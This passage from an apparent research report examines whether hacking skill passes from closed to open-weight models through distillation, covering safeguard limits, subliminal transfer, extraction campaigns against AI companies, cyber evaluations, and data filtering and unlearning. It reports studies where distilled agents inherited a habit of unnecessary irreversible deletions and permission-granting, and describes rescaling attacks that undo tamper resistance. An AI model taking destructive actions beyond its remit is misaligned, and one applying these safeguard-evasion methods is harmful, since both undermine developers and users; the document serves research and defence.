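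In the main comparison, the student was Llama 3.3 70B and the teacher was Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The student recovered about 39% of the gap between its original performance and the teacher's with safeguards bypassed. Stronger teachers produced larger gains. The student had not refused such tasks before training, so greater willingness to answer can't explain the improvement. The researchers also controlled the length of answers, because longer ones tend to get better marks.

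Answers about general science or engineering helped the student much less than answers about chemistry. Harmless chemistry answers helped less than openly harmful ones, so the teacher's safeguards reduced what the student could learn.

Nobody carried out the procedures that the models wrote. Instead, another AI model judged them against reference answers on eight tasks. Human experts who compared pairs of answers to four of these tasks preferred the same answer as the AI judge 88% of the time. But the judge lowered the score for only about half of the mistakes that the researchers had deliberately inserted. The 39% is therefore a share of the difference in how good the written instructions looked to the AI judge.

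Output safeguards have the same basic weakness in cyber as in chemistry. A safeguard that checks each answer for dangerous content will let harmless answers through, and a student can learn from many of them together. The effect of a stronger teacher probably carries over too, at least in direction, because a better programmer's work contains more that the student couldn't have produced itself.

It is less certain that programming is close enough to hacking for the same transfer to occur. Finding a flaw involves much the same work as ordinary debugging, so debugging answers may be as useful to a would-be attacker as harmless chemistry answers were to the student in this study. Developing an exploit could be less closely related to programming, in which case programming answers might help as little as general engineering answers helped with chemistry. Xiaomi's small model was already fairly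 good at repairing software when it failed almost every task that required it to trigger a specified flaw, which is a reason to doubt that programming answers alone would help an attacker much.

Cyber skill may in one respect be easier for a student model to build on than chemistry skill, because a computer can check within seconds whether an attack on a test program worked. A student that succeeds occasionally can therefore keep improving through reinforcement learning, without further help from its teacher. A model learning chemistry has no comparable way to practise. The large gains from reinforcement learning in OpenAI's experiment suggest that this further improvement could be substantial.

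The 39% figure doesn't carry over to cyberattacks, because an attack either works or fails and usually takes many steps. In the earlier example of a 20-step exploit, one failed step ruins the attempt. Suppose the student completes 80% of steps, the teacher completes 98%, and distillation closes 40% of that gap. The student then completes 87.2% of steps, and its chance of finishing the exploit rises from about 1% to 6%, compared with 67% for the teacher. Measured by complete exploits, the student has recovered only about 8% of the gap. A test with partial credit would give a figure between 8% and 40%, so two groups could report very different recovery from the same training.

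### Skill and disposition pass differently

A student can also pick up its teacher's tendencies, sometimes from text that seems unrelated to them. This is called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) describes experiments by Cloud and colleagues (2025) in which a teacher with a particular preference wrote sequences of numbers, and a student trained on the numbers acquired the preference. This happened mainly when teacher and student started from the same pretrained base model.

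One plausible explanation is that each parameter takes part in many tasks. When the student and teacher start as copies of the same model, a change that makes the numbers the student generates more like the teacher's also tends to make its other behavior more like the teacher's. Unrelated models store what they know in different ways, so there is no particular reason to expect the same change to transfer a preference.

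Dang and colleagues tested whether the effect also occurs in agents. They gave a teacher the habit of deleting files and accounts when a reversible action would have worked. The teacher then performed harmless tasks, such as reading files. They removed every record that mentioned deletion, trained students on the remaining records, and tested them in situations where deletion was possible but unnecessary.

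The students chose a destructive action first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. When the commands took effect, 33.9% of the students' attempts irreversibly destroyed something, compared with 6.4% of the original model's. The size of the effect was unpredictable, with rates from 8.8% to 59.8% across three training runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. A more realistic test used longer tasks, and the unwanted habit was giving everybody full permission to use a file. The students' rate was 7.7%, compared with zero for the original model.

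Filtering may also have left its own pattern in the data. In the three runs, the researchers kept only 64, 127 and 245 of the biased teacher's 400 records, but almost all of the control teachers' records. The surviving records were unusual as a group, even though someone inspecting them one at a time would find nothing wrong.

This study shows a change in disposition. The original model already knew how to delete a file, and the student became more likely to do it. If the same happened with hacking, a student might inherit a tendency to break into systems without getting any better at it. That could still be dangerous if the model was already capable. Testers would need to watch what the model does unprompted, because a benchmark that tells the model to attack would not detect the change.

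Prasanna, Tay and Westover (2026), in *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities*, found that skills and dispositions can be separated during distillation. They trained student models in mathematics on the outputs of strong teachers that had a hidden preference for a particular animal. When they used fewer distinct examples and repeated each one more often, keeping the total amount of training the same, the students kept the gain in mathematics but picked up substantially less of the preference. Inoculation prompting had the same effect. In this method, the training prompt asks for the unwanted trait, so that training puts less pressure on the student to adopt it in general.

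The same researchers also trained students on the outputs of models that were hiding an odd behaviour. When asked about it directly, the teachers admitted the behaviour 22% of the time on average, while the students' rate peaked at 65%. The students had picked up knowledge of the behaviour more readily than the habit of concealing it. Most of this difference disappeared when the student and teacher had different base models, which again suggests that a shared base is important for traits that pass this way.

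A skill can pass between unrelated models. In *What a Distilled Model Inherits From Its Teacher*, Yu, Mamidanna and Gorlla (2026) of the AI company CTGT trained versions of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss on the outputs of a Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Flash. The students improved at financial reasoning. The teacher was heavily censored on topics sensitive in China, but the students were no more censored than the original gpt-oss. This fits the other findings, since the teacher and students had different base models and the financial material contained few direct examples of censorship.

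In one of CTGT's comparisons, a student trained on its own outputs reached the same financial score as one trained on the more advanced teacher's outputs, so the improvement may have had little to do with what the teacher knew. The same could be true in studies of cyber skill, including for part of the gain in OpenAI's experiment. Training a student on its own attempts at the programming and security tasks would have been a good check.

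People who train a student on a commercial model's harmless answers want its skills without its refusals, and the evidence suggests that they roughly get this. Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers to refuse requests that contained a secret trigger, and the teachers then refused 99–100% of them. Students trained on the teachers' text refused about 1% of such requests on average, hardly more than before training. When students instead learned from the teachers' full output probabilities on ordinary written requests, the average was 57.5%. The trigger almost never affects the words of an ordinary answer, so a student that sees only the words has little chance to learn it.

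Ordinary safety training resembles this in that a model refuses only when it receives a harmful request. A student trained only on answers to harmless requests therefore has no refusals to copy. The comparison isn't exact, because ordinary refusals depend on what a request means rather than on a secret word. The student may also keep some of any safety training it had before distillation.

### Can benchmark knowledge pass through numbers?

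In an October 2026 experiment, Mansurov and colleagues trained teachers on benchmark questions, had them write either number sequences or answers to ordinary requests, and trained students on this text. They reported that the students' benchmark scores rose, even when the students had seen only numbers. If knowledge passes this way, a student might conceivably learn to hack from text that no filter could flag.

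On GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, four students gained an average of 3.2 points with number sequences and 4.8 with ordinary text. The test has only 198 questions, so these gains amount to about six and ten questions. For a single student, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two scores is about ±9 points, assuming the scores are independent. All four students improved with both kinds of text, which makes it less likely that chance alone explains the gains.

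A control experiment weakens the claim about number sequences. The smallest student's GPQA score rose by 3.5 points when it learned from sequences written by a teacher trained on the benchmark, but it also rose by 2.0 points when the teacher had no such training. That is a difference of three questions. With ordinary text the difference was ten questions, which is better evidence but still comes from only one student on one small test.

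The students' starting scores are another problem. They began at 24–29% on GPQA, where guessing among the four answers gives 25%. A student this close to guessing can gain a few points by learning to answer in the expected format or to favour certain answer letters, without learning any science. The teacher had also trained on a collection that includes the test questions, so what the students learned from it could have been traces of memorised answers, which wouldn't help with a new question.

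The results on ARC-Challenge, a school-level science test with 1,172 questions, are stronger in one respect, because the teacher had trained on questions separate from those in the test. The smallest Qwen student rose from 50.0% to 56.3% after learning from numbers, while numbers from the control teacher lowered its score to 47.4%. That difference is too large to be sampling error on the test questions. But the scores of the two Gemma students, from Google's family of open-weight models, moved by only −0.2 and +0.2 points with numbers, and by less than a point with ordinary text. One of them began at 89%, above its teacher, and had little to gain, but the other began at 78% and had plenty of room to improve. The average gain on this test therefore came almost entirely from the two Qwen students.

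These results make it plausible that some benchmark performance can pass between closely related small models through unrelated text, but they are not evidence that cyber skill can. Mansurov and colleagues did not test any hacking tasks, and choosing among four answers is much simpler than carrying out a long attack in which each step depends on the last. They suggest that a property passes through text when it affects many of the teacher's word choices, and is lost when it appears only under special conditions. Much of an attacker's skill may appear only under such conditions, since knowing how to get past a particular defence is unlikely to change how a model continues a list of numbers.

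The need for a shared base model would limit the danger further. In this study, every student came from the same model family as its teacher. An outsider who distils a closed commercial model can't download its parameters and normally starts from a different model. That student would probably have to learn any hacking skill from what the teacher's text shows about programs and how to investigate them.

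## What open-weight models show about inherited capability

American AI companies accuse several Chinese competitors of distilling their models without permission, on a far larger scale than in the researchers' experiments. Some of the accused companies publish open-weight models that are fairly good at hacking, and those models may have inherited the skill from closed ones.

The suspicion is right only if four things are true: the companies extracted outputs from closed models, they extracted enough to make a difference, the open models learned something useful for hacking from those outputs, and the open models are better at hacking than they would have been without them. The public evidence is good for the first, weaker for the second and third, and almost absent for the last.

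### What the American companies report

In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A second report in September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), named more companies and gave much larger numbers:

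| Company | Report | Period counted | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | Not specified | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | February | Not specified | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February | Not specified | Over 13 million |
| Xiaomi | September | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 |
| Alibaba | September | May to July | Over 151 million |
| Moonshot AI | September | May to July | Over 23 million |
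| Zhipu | September | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | September | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million |

Anthropic says it attributed the campaigns with high confidence. For the February cases, it compared network addresses, request metadata and infrastructure, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors. It traced the metadata to specific researchers at DeepSeek and matched it to the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. These claims are specific and would be hard to explain innocently, but outsiders can't check the underlying records. Anthropic also competes with these companies and supports export controls on advanced chips, and it argues that distillation strengthens the case for those controls.

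OpenAI was less certain about the campaign it described on 30 September. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, reports that activity began at a low level on 1 July and reached 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. OpenAI linked a "core cluster" to people working on behalf of Moonshot but published no technical evidence for this, and it could not tell whether all the activity was related. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* says the attempts were "not necessarily successful". In July, Moonshot had denied that its newest model, Kimi K3, came from distillation, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had said it was "too early" to judge whether Moonshot had distilled OpenAI's models.

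The US government goes further than either company. On 8 September, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known as Z.ai outside China). The agencies say the distillation campaigns began by late 2024, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as saying that distillation forms "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

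At least some of these companies very likely extracted outputs on a large scale. The claim that extraction is the core of their strategy needs different evidence, because a company can extract many outputs it could have done without.

### How much, when and about what

Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI estimates that the 16 million exchanges in Anthropic's February report contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. The Center for a New American Security (2026), a Washington think tank, cites this estimate in a paper also called *Adversarial Distillation* and compares it with the estimated 6.4 billion tokens of supervised fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's R1 model. It concludes that even if the extracted tokens were split three ways, each share would exceed R1's data "by orders of magnitude".

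An equal split would have given each company roughly 8 to 21 times R1's fine-tuning data, which is closer to one order of magnitude. The actual split was very unequal, with DeepSeek accounting for less than 1% of the exchanges. If all exchanges were about equally long, DeepSeek got between one and four billion tokens, less than R1's fine-tuning data, and Moonshot got about 30 to 80 billion.

Either amount could still matter, since 1,000 well-chosen examples were enough to change a model's performance at mathematics. But the number of exchanges is a poor guide to the number of training examples. According to Anthropic, Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up material it had already collected. Some of Moonshot's exchanges were customer requests that it had passed to Claude, and Anthropic says only that Moonshot kept at least some of these.

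Timing rules out some of the largest numbers. A model can't learn from an exchange that took place after its training ended, and the three open-weight models with the best public cyber tests came out before much of the reported activity:

- DeepSeek released V4-Pro in about April 2026, three months before the 12.1 million exchanges that Anthropic counted in July. The only earlier DeepSeek campaign in Anthropic's two reports is the one with 150,000 exchanges.
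- Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June, so at least part of its June and July campaign came too late.
- Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, more than a week before the peak that OpenAI recorded. Some of its 23 million exchanges with Claude could have contributed, along with the 3.4 million from before February.

Anthropic can count only the campaigns it detects, and these companies may also have used other providers' models. Even so, the total of the numbers in the table should not be taken as an explanation of how well these three models hack.

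In February, Anthropic listed reasoning, tool use and coding as the main targets of the exchanges, and its more detailed lists for each company include no cyber tasks. The September report describes one clear exception. Before releasing GLM-5.3, Zhipu turned public vulnerability data into capture-the-flag challenges and collected solutions from another American company's best model. It had first tried Anthropic's Fable model but gave up, Anthropic says, because the model's cyber safeguards made the attempt less productive. Zhipu used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade the other model's answers.

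Zhipu's campaign was evidently aimed at hacking skill, but GLM-5.2 was already out, so the campaign can't explain that model's test results. If GLM-5.2, V4-Pro and Kimi K3 inherited hacking skill from closed models, it probably came mostly from answers about programming and general agent work, judging by the known campaigns.

Anthropic says its own research found that a distilled model "can help achieve dangerous capabilities" in cyber even when the exchanges it was trained on contain little about the subject. This explanation depends on that kind of transfer, but Anthropic gives no figures, so we can't tell whether the effect is large enough to matter. OpenAI's experiment with reasoning traces offers only partial support, because its training material included defensive security work.

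### How far behind the open models are

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how many months open models trail closed ones by finding the earlier closed model that performs about as well as a new open one. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, at all four difficulty levels of a set of 70 short cyber tasks. On simulated networks, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, released nearly seven months before it. AISI therefore estimated a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

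DeepSeek V4-Pro fits this estimate less well. It was about five months behind on the short tasks, but on The Last Ones, the 32-step attack on a company network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best models at hacking even at release. V4-Pro was far cheaper to run, though. At advertised prices, a full-length attempt cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus, which helps if the model fails by chance but not if it always fails at the same step.

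Kimi K3 then became the strongest open-weight model the institute had tested. The institute evaluated it in July together with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The table combines figures from UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) with the more exact percentages in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*:

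| Test | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| ExploitBench, full code execution (of 41 tasks) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| The Last Ones, average steps reached (of 32) | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Every ExploitBench task starts from a known flaw in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, and the highest level is full code execution. Kimi K3 scored 32.2%, all of it from the easier levels. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits, and the American models had their system-level safeguards switched off, so the comparison reflects capability rather than refusals.

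Kimi K3 may be only the usual few months behind the closed models, despite the large gap in scores in this table. It averaged 17 steps on The Last Ones, close to the 16 averaged by Opus 4.6, which was five months older. The closed models had improved very quickly in those five months, so the same lag in time produced a much larger gap in scores. AISI had said that its estimate could not be used to predict whether open models would repeat the jumps of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and by July Kimi K3 had not repeated them.

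The gap also depends on how many steps a test requires in a row. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones in one of ten attempts, while the two best American models did so in six and seven. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a single failure ended the attempt, a model that finishes 10% of the time would succeed at 93.1% of individual steps (0.931³² ≈ 0.10), and one that finishes 65% of the time would succeed at 98.7%. These rates imply averages of about 12 and 26 completed steps per attempt, not far from the 17 and 28.5 that the institutes observed. A difference of less than six percentage points in per-step reliability could therefore account for most of the gap on this network. The calculation doesn't show why attempts fail. A model may stop because it lacks a hacking technique or because it loses track of a long task, and AISI notes that its own results don't show the cause either.

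A separate evaluation points towards the second cause. In Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model solved self-contained tasks that included browser exploitation and memory corruption. It was also the first open-weight model to solve a challenge on CyScenarioBench, Irregular's test of long attacks. Closed models had begun to solve these challenges in early 2026. Kimi K3 solved nothing on FrontierCyber, where the targets are real systems. Irregular concludes that the gap lies less in basic security knowledge than in staying coherent over long tasks and recovering from setbacks.

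### Why the open models fall short at exploits

The Decoder suggests that American safeguards explain Kimi K3's poor exploit results. If Moonshot trained the model mostly on Claude's answers, those answers would have covered programming and agent work but very few advanced attacks, because Anthropic's classifiers block such requests. Kimi K3 would then have learned to program well but not to exploit vulnerabilities.

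Zhipu's experience with Fable gives this idea some support, since a distiller ran into the safeguards and went elsewhere. The Decoder argues that the joint evaluation also supports it, because the American models showed their exploit skill only with safeguards off. That is weak evidence, because it shows that customers could not easily have obtained the skill, but not that Kimi K3 would have learned it from those models.

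Another possibility is that the teachers weren't especially good at exploits either. Anthropic says the campaigns it detected targeted its Opus models. Opus 4.6 almost never turned a known Firefox flaw into a working exploit, so a student could not have learned much about exploitation from its outputs, with or without safeguards. The US science adviser, Michael Kratsios, has accused Moonshot of distilling Fable, a stronger model. But in the ten-day sample of Moonshot's traffic that Anthropic describes, the vast majority of requests went to Opus.

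Another possible explanation is that distillation transfers programming skill more easily than exploit skill, even from a teacher that has both and answers everything. An exploit needs a long chain of correct decisions, and copying another model's text may improve each decision only slightly. Results from an earlier Moonshot model are a reason to be cautious about any explanation specific to hacking. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematical reasoning. American safeguards don't block mathematics, so something else must have caused that weakness, and it may have held back the model's hacking too.

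A shortage of computing power could be one such cause. Export controls limit Chinese companies' access to advanced chips, and reinforcement learning on long attacks takes a lot of computation. When Xiaomi gave two of its models the same kind of cyber practice, the one with more parameters and more reinforcement learning did much better at exploits. But size alone can't be the problem for Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is nearly three times as many as Xiaomi's larger model, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, which scored 47.9% on ExploitBench in Xiaomi's own tests.

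That comparison makes it more plausible that Kimi K3 had too little cyber training. Xiaomi reports a score of 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, close to the institutes' average for the leading American models, so the two sets of tests may be roughly comparable. Xiaomi describes training its models to trigger known flaws, and its Pro model's ExploitBench score nearly tripled in one generation, though cyber practice can't account for the whole rise. Xiaomi also isn't a clear example of a company that succeeded without distillation, because Anthropic accuses it of using Claude to generate training data in March and April.

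Several of these explanations are probably true. Of those specific to hacking, a shortage of cyber training has the most direct evidence, because other groups have given open models such training and their scores rose. The safeguards explanation is reasonable but rests mainly on one company's account of one campaign. None of this evidence shows how much of the open models' skill came from closed models.

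### What they would have learned anyway

The Center for a New American Security argues that distillation must be useful, since it would otherwise be strange for companies in a very competitive market to spend money on it. This is a fair argument, but distillation could be useful because it saves time and computing power, without making the finished model any better at hacking than it would eventually have become. Reaching the same level six months earlier is still valuable to the company and to an attacker who uses its model.

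Open models can also learn hacking from one another. *CyberFactory* used GLM-5.2 as the teacher for a version of Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, and the student became better than GLM-5.2 at triggering flaws. That stage did not require a closed model. However, the think tank points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's skills, others can freely distil them from that developer's model. Some of the student's skill may therefore have come from Claude through GLM-5.2.

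Measuring the effect of distillation directly would require training the same model with and without the distilled data, keeping everything else the same. Outsiders don't have the companies' starting models or data, and the think tank estimates that training runs at this scale cost hundreds of millions of dollars. It adds that comparing finished models can't replace this experiment. Chinese models tend to be closer to American ones on programming than on abstract puzzles, which might mean that programming is easier to distil, or only that the companies spent their limited resources on the more marketable skill.

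### Telling the explanations apart

Smaller experiments would help show what limits Kimi K3's offensive capability. Its weights are public, so a government institute could train one copy on exploit tasks and another on the same amount of ordinary programming, then test both on unfamiliar software. If the first copy improved much more, the original model probably lacked examples of exploits or practice with them. If neither improved much, the limits would more likely come from the model's general reliability or the computing power used in its earlier training.

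This experiment couldn't separate the effect of American safeguards from that of Moonshot's own choices, because in both cases the model would have seen too few exploits. A closed-model provider could separate them by sending the same security requests to one of its models, once with safeguards on and once with them off, and training two identical students on the two sets of answers. If the safeguards explanation is right, the student trained on the answers given without safeguards should be clearly better at exploits. A third student, trained only on ordinary programming answers, would show how much hacking skill transfers without any security material. The chemistry study compared training materials in a similar way, at a fraction of the cost of training a large model from scratch.

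Comparing GLM-5.3 with GLM-5.2 is an easier but less conclusive test. GLM-5.3 is the only model whose developer is known to have tried to improve its hacking skill before release. If it improved on GLM-5.2 far more at exploits than at programming, targeted distillation would be a likely reason. But Zhipu could also have used its new capture-the-flag challenges for reinforcement learning without a teacher model, and the scores alone would not show which method it used.

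## Removing cyber material or skill from a model

Anyone can download Kimi K3 and give it the exploit training it may have lacked, and Moonshot can no longer prevent this. A developer who wants to publish a model's weights without its hacking skill has to act before release. The developer can filter the training data, removing selected material so the model never learns from it, or suppress the skill during or after training. Most of the evidence on both methods comes from biology and medicine, which differ from hacking in important ways.

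### How a filter works

A filter scores every document in the training data for how likely it is to contain the unwanted material. The score may come from a list of suspicious words or from another language model, though running a large model over an entire pretraining corpus usually costs too much. The developer then chooses a threshold, drops every document that scores above it, and trains a model from scratch on the rest. To measure the effect, researchers train a second model on the unfiltered data and test both models on the unwanted subject and on related subjects that they want the model to keep.

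A finer version of the method scores individual tokens. The developer can either replace a flagged token with a blank placeholder or mask it. The model still reads a masked token as context for later tokens, but it is not trained to predict it.

The threshold determines how the filter balances two kinds of error. Imagine a collection of one million commits, of which 20,000 would teach a model something about exploitable flaws:

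| | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commits caught | 18,000 (90%) | 19,800 (99%) |
| Dangerous commits missed | 2,000 | 200 |
| Ordinary commits removed by mistake | 49,000 (5%) | 196,000 (20%) |
| Share of the collection removed | 6.7% | 21.6% |

Even at the lenient threshold, almost three-quarters of the removed commits are harmless, because ordinary commits outnumber dangerous ones by 49 to one. The strict threshold misses 90% fewer dangerous commits but removes four times as many ordinary ones.

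The errors would also be systematic. Most false alarms would be commits that look like security fixes, such as checks on lengths and permissions, which a programming model ought to learn from. The misses would include real security fixes whose messages don't mention security, such as "fix length check". It's hard to say how much 2,000 misses would matter. CTF-Dojo's student models improved a lot after training on only 486 examples, but each was a complete worked attack, and a model learns far more from one of those than from a commit.

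### Evidence from biology and medicine

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of a model's pretraining data. The model's accuracy on hazardous multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's advantage over chance. Performance on ordinary science, prose and code didn't drop significantly. But the code result doesn't show how a cybersecurity filter would affect coding, because this filter didn't target code.

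The same project showed that a filter can do well in preliminary tests and fail in use. The most accurate classifier in those tests was a large model with written instructions. When the researchers added it to their filter as a second check, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than the one trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suspect that their synthetic test documents were too unlike real training data. A security filter tested on tidy, clearly labelled examples could fail in the same way on real commits.

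*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) found a larger effect and tested whether it would withstand an attacker. The researchers used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents related to hazardous biology, then flagged every training document containing two or more of them. Their strong filter dropped all the flagged documents, 8.42% of the pretraining data. A weaker version used a small classifier to restore some harmless documents in the final stage of training. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens.

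A model could score 46% on the benchmark the researchers used just by choosing the longest answer. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also ran a version in which the model never saw the options together. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

The researchers then simulated an attack by retraining the models on the kind of biology text that the filter had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted this for 10,000 training steps and about 305 million tokens, whereas retraining could undo earlier protections within several hundred steps. But the whole attack took about 17 hours on two processors, so an attacker could easily continue for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good training material would be a bigger obstacle than computing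 power, because the benchmark and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce and truly dangerous material would probably be harder to assemble.

The filtered models did well on questions about hazardous topics that they could not answer from memory when they were given a passage containing the answer. Circuit breaking, which trains a model so that hazardous text disrupts its internal processing, made it much harder for the models to use such passages. No combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the passages.

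Filtering whole documents is crude because unwanted material can appear in documents that are mostly about something else. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, learned some basic French from phrases scattered through English pages. Rathi and Radford (2026) give this example in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* to explain why they filtered individual tokens. Their models had at most 1.8 billion parameters, too few to show dangerous skills, so they instead tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving knowledge of biology, a related subject.

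Removing medical tokens from the training data left the largest model as bad at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computation. When whole documents were removed instead, the equivalent reduction was only about 30 times. Token filtering made the model slightly worse at biology and had no visible effect on subjects further from medicine. Both kinds of filtering became more effective as the models grew, but Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse in much larger models, which might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses.

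The method is sensitive to labelling errors. When the researchers flipped some labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier if the model is large enough, though it also makes the model somewhat worse at everything else. Labels would probably contain more errors on code than on medicine, because even the Linux kernel's own developers can't always tell which fixes matter for security.

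Rathi and Radford also measured how much medical text an attacker would need to train each model on to make it match an unfiltered one. Compared with undoing RMU, a common method of suppressing knowledge after training, undoing token removal took 13 times as much text, and undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. *Deep Ignorance* reported a much larger advantage for document filtering. The discrepancy may arise because Rathi and Radford measured how well models predicted medical articles, while *Deep Ignorance* tested how well they answered questions. A model can quickly get better at predicting articles by picking up their vocabulary and style, but it needs the facts to answer questions.

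### Why missing data does not guarantee resistance

Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, argue that an attacker may not have to put back what the filter took out, because the information a model contains doesn't determine how fast it learns.

A model with only two parameters, a and b, shows why. It multiplies its input by the product ab, so it behaves identically whether a and b are both 1 or a is 8 and b is 1/8. Now train it to change that product. If g is the slope of the error with respect to the product and η is a small step size, one step of ordinary training changes a by −ηgb and b by −ηga. The product therefore changes by about

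Δ(ab) ≈ −ηg(a² + b²)

This is −2ηg for the first version and about −64ηg for the second. The two versions give the same answers before training, but the second initially learns about 32 times faster. An attacker who has a real language model's weights can rescale some of its parameters in a similar way, with no extra data and very little computation.

Rosati and colleagues tried this on the *Deep Ignorance* models. They trained each model on benchmark questions for 293 steps, then tested it on those questions and on others it had not seen:

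| Model | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on unseen questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 68.9% | 60.0% |
| Filtered | 58.5% | 45.3% |
| Filtered, rescaled to learn faster | 69.3% | 54.0% |
| Unfiltered, rescaled to learn more slowly | 61.5% | 42.7% |

Rescaling brought the filtered model level with the unfiltered one on the training questions. It also made the unfiltered model look about as resistant as the filtered one. Rosati and colleagues conclude that filtering may provide little or no resistance once scaling is taken into account.

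The results on unseen questions are less damaging to the case for filtering. Rescaling closed about 59% of the original 14.7-point gap, leaving six points. It's unclear whether that remaining difference is real, because each model had three runs and results varied by several points between them. The attack was also much shorter than the one in *Deep Ignorance*, and it used questions instead of biology text. A model trained on questions may learn shortcuts such as favouring long answers, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that the filtered model recovered the missing biology.

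The theoretical argument is stronger than the experiment. A developer can't guarantee that retraining will be slow just by leaving some documents out of the training data, because the guarantee would have to hold however an attacker rescales the model. A model trained on filtered data is independent of the removed documents, but it may have learned much of what it needs for the same task from the documents that remain.

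### Suppressing a skill during or after training

Before researchers tried filtering for this purpose, most of them tried to remove knowledge from finished models, which they call unlearning. The simplest method, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step so that the model gets worse at predicting the unwanted text. RMU instead pushes the model's internal activity on such text towards a random pattern, and is designed to leave its processing of other text unchanged. These methods can lower test scores considerably, but a small amount of retraining tends to restore the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues quote an explanation by Jain and colleagues (2023), who found that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" around a capability and leaves the capability intact.

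Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, moved the suppression into pretraining. They first removed the most medical documents, amounting to 20% of the training tokens. After every 50 steps of ordinary training on the remainder, they took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents. The model therefore developed its other abilities while training repeatedly pushed it away from medicine. The table gives the results for their largest models, with about one billion parameters:

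| Method | Medical text needed to match an unfiltered model | Increase in error on biology questions |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.10 million tokens | 0.44 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.15 million tokens | 1.13 |
| Token filtering | 0.23 million tokens | 1.01 |
| *DETER* | 2.09 million tokens | 0.59 |

*DETER* took about 20 times as much retraining to undo as filtering alone, and did less damage to the model's ability in biology than either RMU or token filtering. Its advantage over filtering grew with model size, from about three times as much retraining in the smallest model. Glarou and Jaggi found that starting the suppression later in pretraining made it even harder to undo, but in larger models the later start did more harm to the abilities they wanted to keep.

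The 2.09 million tokens are a small amount, about one ten-thousandth of the model's pretraining text. The measure is again how well the model predicts medical articles, which may reflect style as much as knowledge. On medical questions, the suppressed model remained worse than the filtered model throughout a longer attack, as its developers intended, but by the end it was no worse than the model with token filtering. Suppression during pretraining therefore seems to delay an attacker more than other methods do at first, but there is less evidence that it continues to help.

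### Would removal work for hacking?

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of the documents, but not for general tendencies. They note that models trained without toxic text have sometimes been easier to manipulate into harmful behaviour than unfiltered ones.

Filtering security text out of pretraining would probably weaken a model's ability to exploit vulnerabilities more than its ability to find them, because exploitation relies more on precise knowledge from security writing. Claude Opus 5 is also weaker at exploitation, but Anthropic attributes that to leaving out offensive practice, which is different from filtering pretraining text.

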